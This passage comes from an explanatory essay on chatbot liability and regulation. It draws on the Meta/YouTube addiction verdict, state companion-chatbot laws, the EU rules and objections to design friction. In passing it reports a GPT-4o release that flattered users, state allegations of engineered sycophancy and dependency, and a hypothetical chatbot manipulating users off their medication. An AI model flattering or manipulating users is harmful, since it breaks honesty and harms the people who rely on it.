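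The jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that Meta's share of the total was 70%, or $4.2 million. These sums are tiny for either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

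The judge refused both companies a new trial in June, and both filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). One likely issue on appeal is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that shields companies from responsibility for what other people post. The plaintiff's lawyers had avoided Section 230 by focusing on features such as autoplay.

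### What a case against a chatbot would need

A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, but the seven questions are a useful guide to what someone suing over a chatbot would have to prove.

A plaintiff would first have to identify a design choice that a careful company would have avoided. A teaser that holds back part of an answer fits that description much better than an open text box. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o after its own staff had noticed that it flattered users, and someone harmed by that version could use the staff's warnings to argue that the company knew of the danger.

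Showing that the design was a substantial factor in the harm would be harder, because Hanna's reliance would have grown even with an untuned chatbot. To blame the proactive offers, she would need evidence of how she would have used the chatbot without them, and the best evidence would be the company's A/B tests. This could discourage companies from testing for harm, since harmful findings can be used against them in court. But jurors must also answer a question on the verdict form about what the company should have known, so avoiding tests is a risky defence.

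Hanna would also struggle to show an injury that a court would take seriously. The plaintiff in K.G.M. had depression and anxiety, while Hanna's complaint is that she writes emails slowly. The jury in that case was asked about danger to minors, and Hanna is an adult. A teenager made ill by a companion chatbot would have a stronger case, as would someone whose assistant had encouraged their delusions.

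Section 230 may protect chatbot companies less than social media companies, because a chatbot company's own model generates the replies, whereas the posts on Instagram are written by other people.

State governments are already suing over a general assistant. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated lawsuits that the attorneys general of eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight lawsuits mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public about safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and dependency. One of the harms they list is damage to critical thinking, which is closer to Hanna's situation than anything in K.G.M. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the states win on the claim that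 OpenAI misled the public, the company might have to change what it says about ChatGPT more than how ChatGPT works.

### Laws on companion chatbots and addictive design

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. The laws mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, respond properly to people in crisis, and protect minors.

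California's law, in force since January 2026, does little about engagement. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break every three hours. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), the newer laws in Washington and Oregon go further by restricting manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* applies this restriction to techniques that cause a companion chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with a minor. An offer to compare caterers' quotes would not count as such a technique, even if Hanna were 15. The law also excludes "general virtual assistants", according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Courts may have to decide whether that exclusion covers a product like ChatGPT, which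 some people use as a companion and others for spreadsheets.

In October 2026, New York added a stricter law that bans about a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state can seek damages or have a chatbot shut down. Like the other companion laws, it covers how a chatbot relates to a child but not how many tasks people give it.

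California's newer legislation may cover general assistants, because it applies to chatbot developers more broadly. In September 2026 the state began requiring developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they have tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit. The new laws also limit chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Session limits would do little to reduce reliance in a pupil who gets each piece of homework done in one message. The risk assessments could do more if auditors treated lost learning as a risk.

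The European Union has also acted on addictive design, mainly in feeds. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications breached the Digital Services Act. That law's ban on manipulative interfaces applies to online platforms, which store users' content and distribute it to the public. An assistant that talks with users privately doesn't easily fit that definition.

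The EU's AI Act covers general assistants. It prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot designed to flatter people into abandoning their medication might break this rule, but one that honestly offers to write a user's emails and does it well for ten years would not.

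### Objections to limiting reliance

Many people would object that an adult is entitled to let a chatbot write all her emails. Laws that protect only children mostly avoid this objection, and so do tools that people choose for themselves. When Allcott and colleagues offered people limits on their social media use, most set limits and kept them. Chen and Gero's participants similarly wanted to turn frictions on and off depending on the task.

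The objection is stronger against changes that users can't refuse. Someone who has thought about a break-up for months may want a frank opinion, and more questions could feel evasive. One of Chen and Gero's participants, who had already settled on an argument, wanted supporting facts from the questioning chatbot but kept getting questions.

Friction also makes a product less useful, and it can put off people who hardly rely on the product while doing little to change the habits of those who rely on it heavily. Adding three minutes to each email would have cancelled the time the chatbot saved Hanna in January, and she might have gone back to writing her own. In October, the chatbot would still have saved her fifteen minutes despite the same friction. Friction is therefore more likely to work early, before a skill has faded.

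Users can also switch to a product that doesn't have this friction. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a proposed settlement with more than 50 attorneys general, worth up to $17 billion and subject to court approval, while denying their allegations. The settlement includes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift. Meta then urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, because teenagers who are restricted on one app "simply move to another". Meta would benefit from restrictions on its competitors, but it is probably right that restricted teenagers switch apps.

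Under Meta's settlement, the daily limit falls to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The stricter terms may no longer apply if a new, similar app attracts at least 5 million teenagers for at least 30 minutes a day, four months in a row, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026).

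The settlement also requires an independent auditor with access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. The sample test would need an auditor with similar access. But the auditor's reports on Meta will probably stay confidential. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wants companies to be required to show that harm has fallen, not only that they have added protections.

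Users can also get around rules that apply to only one kind of chatbot by switching to another. If Washington's exclusion covers ChatGPT, a teenager whose companion app becomes less clingy could have much the same conversation on ChatGPT. Adults could switch even more easily, since a competitor's chatbot will draft an email without asking them to write 20 words first. Feedback like Maier and colleagues' gives people less reason to switch, because they can still get the full answer whenever they ask.
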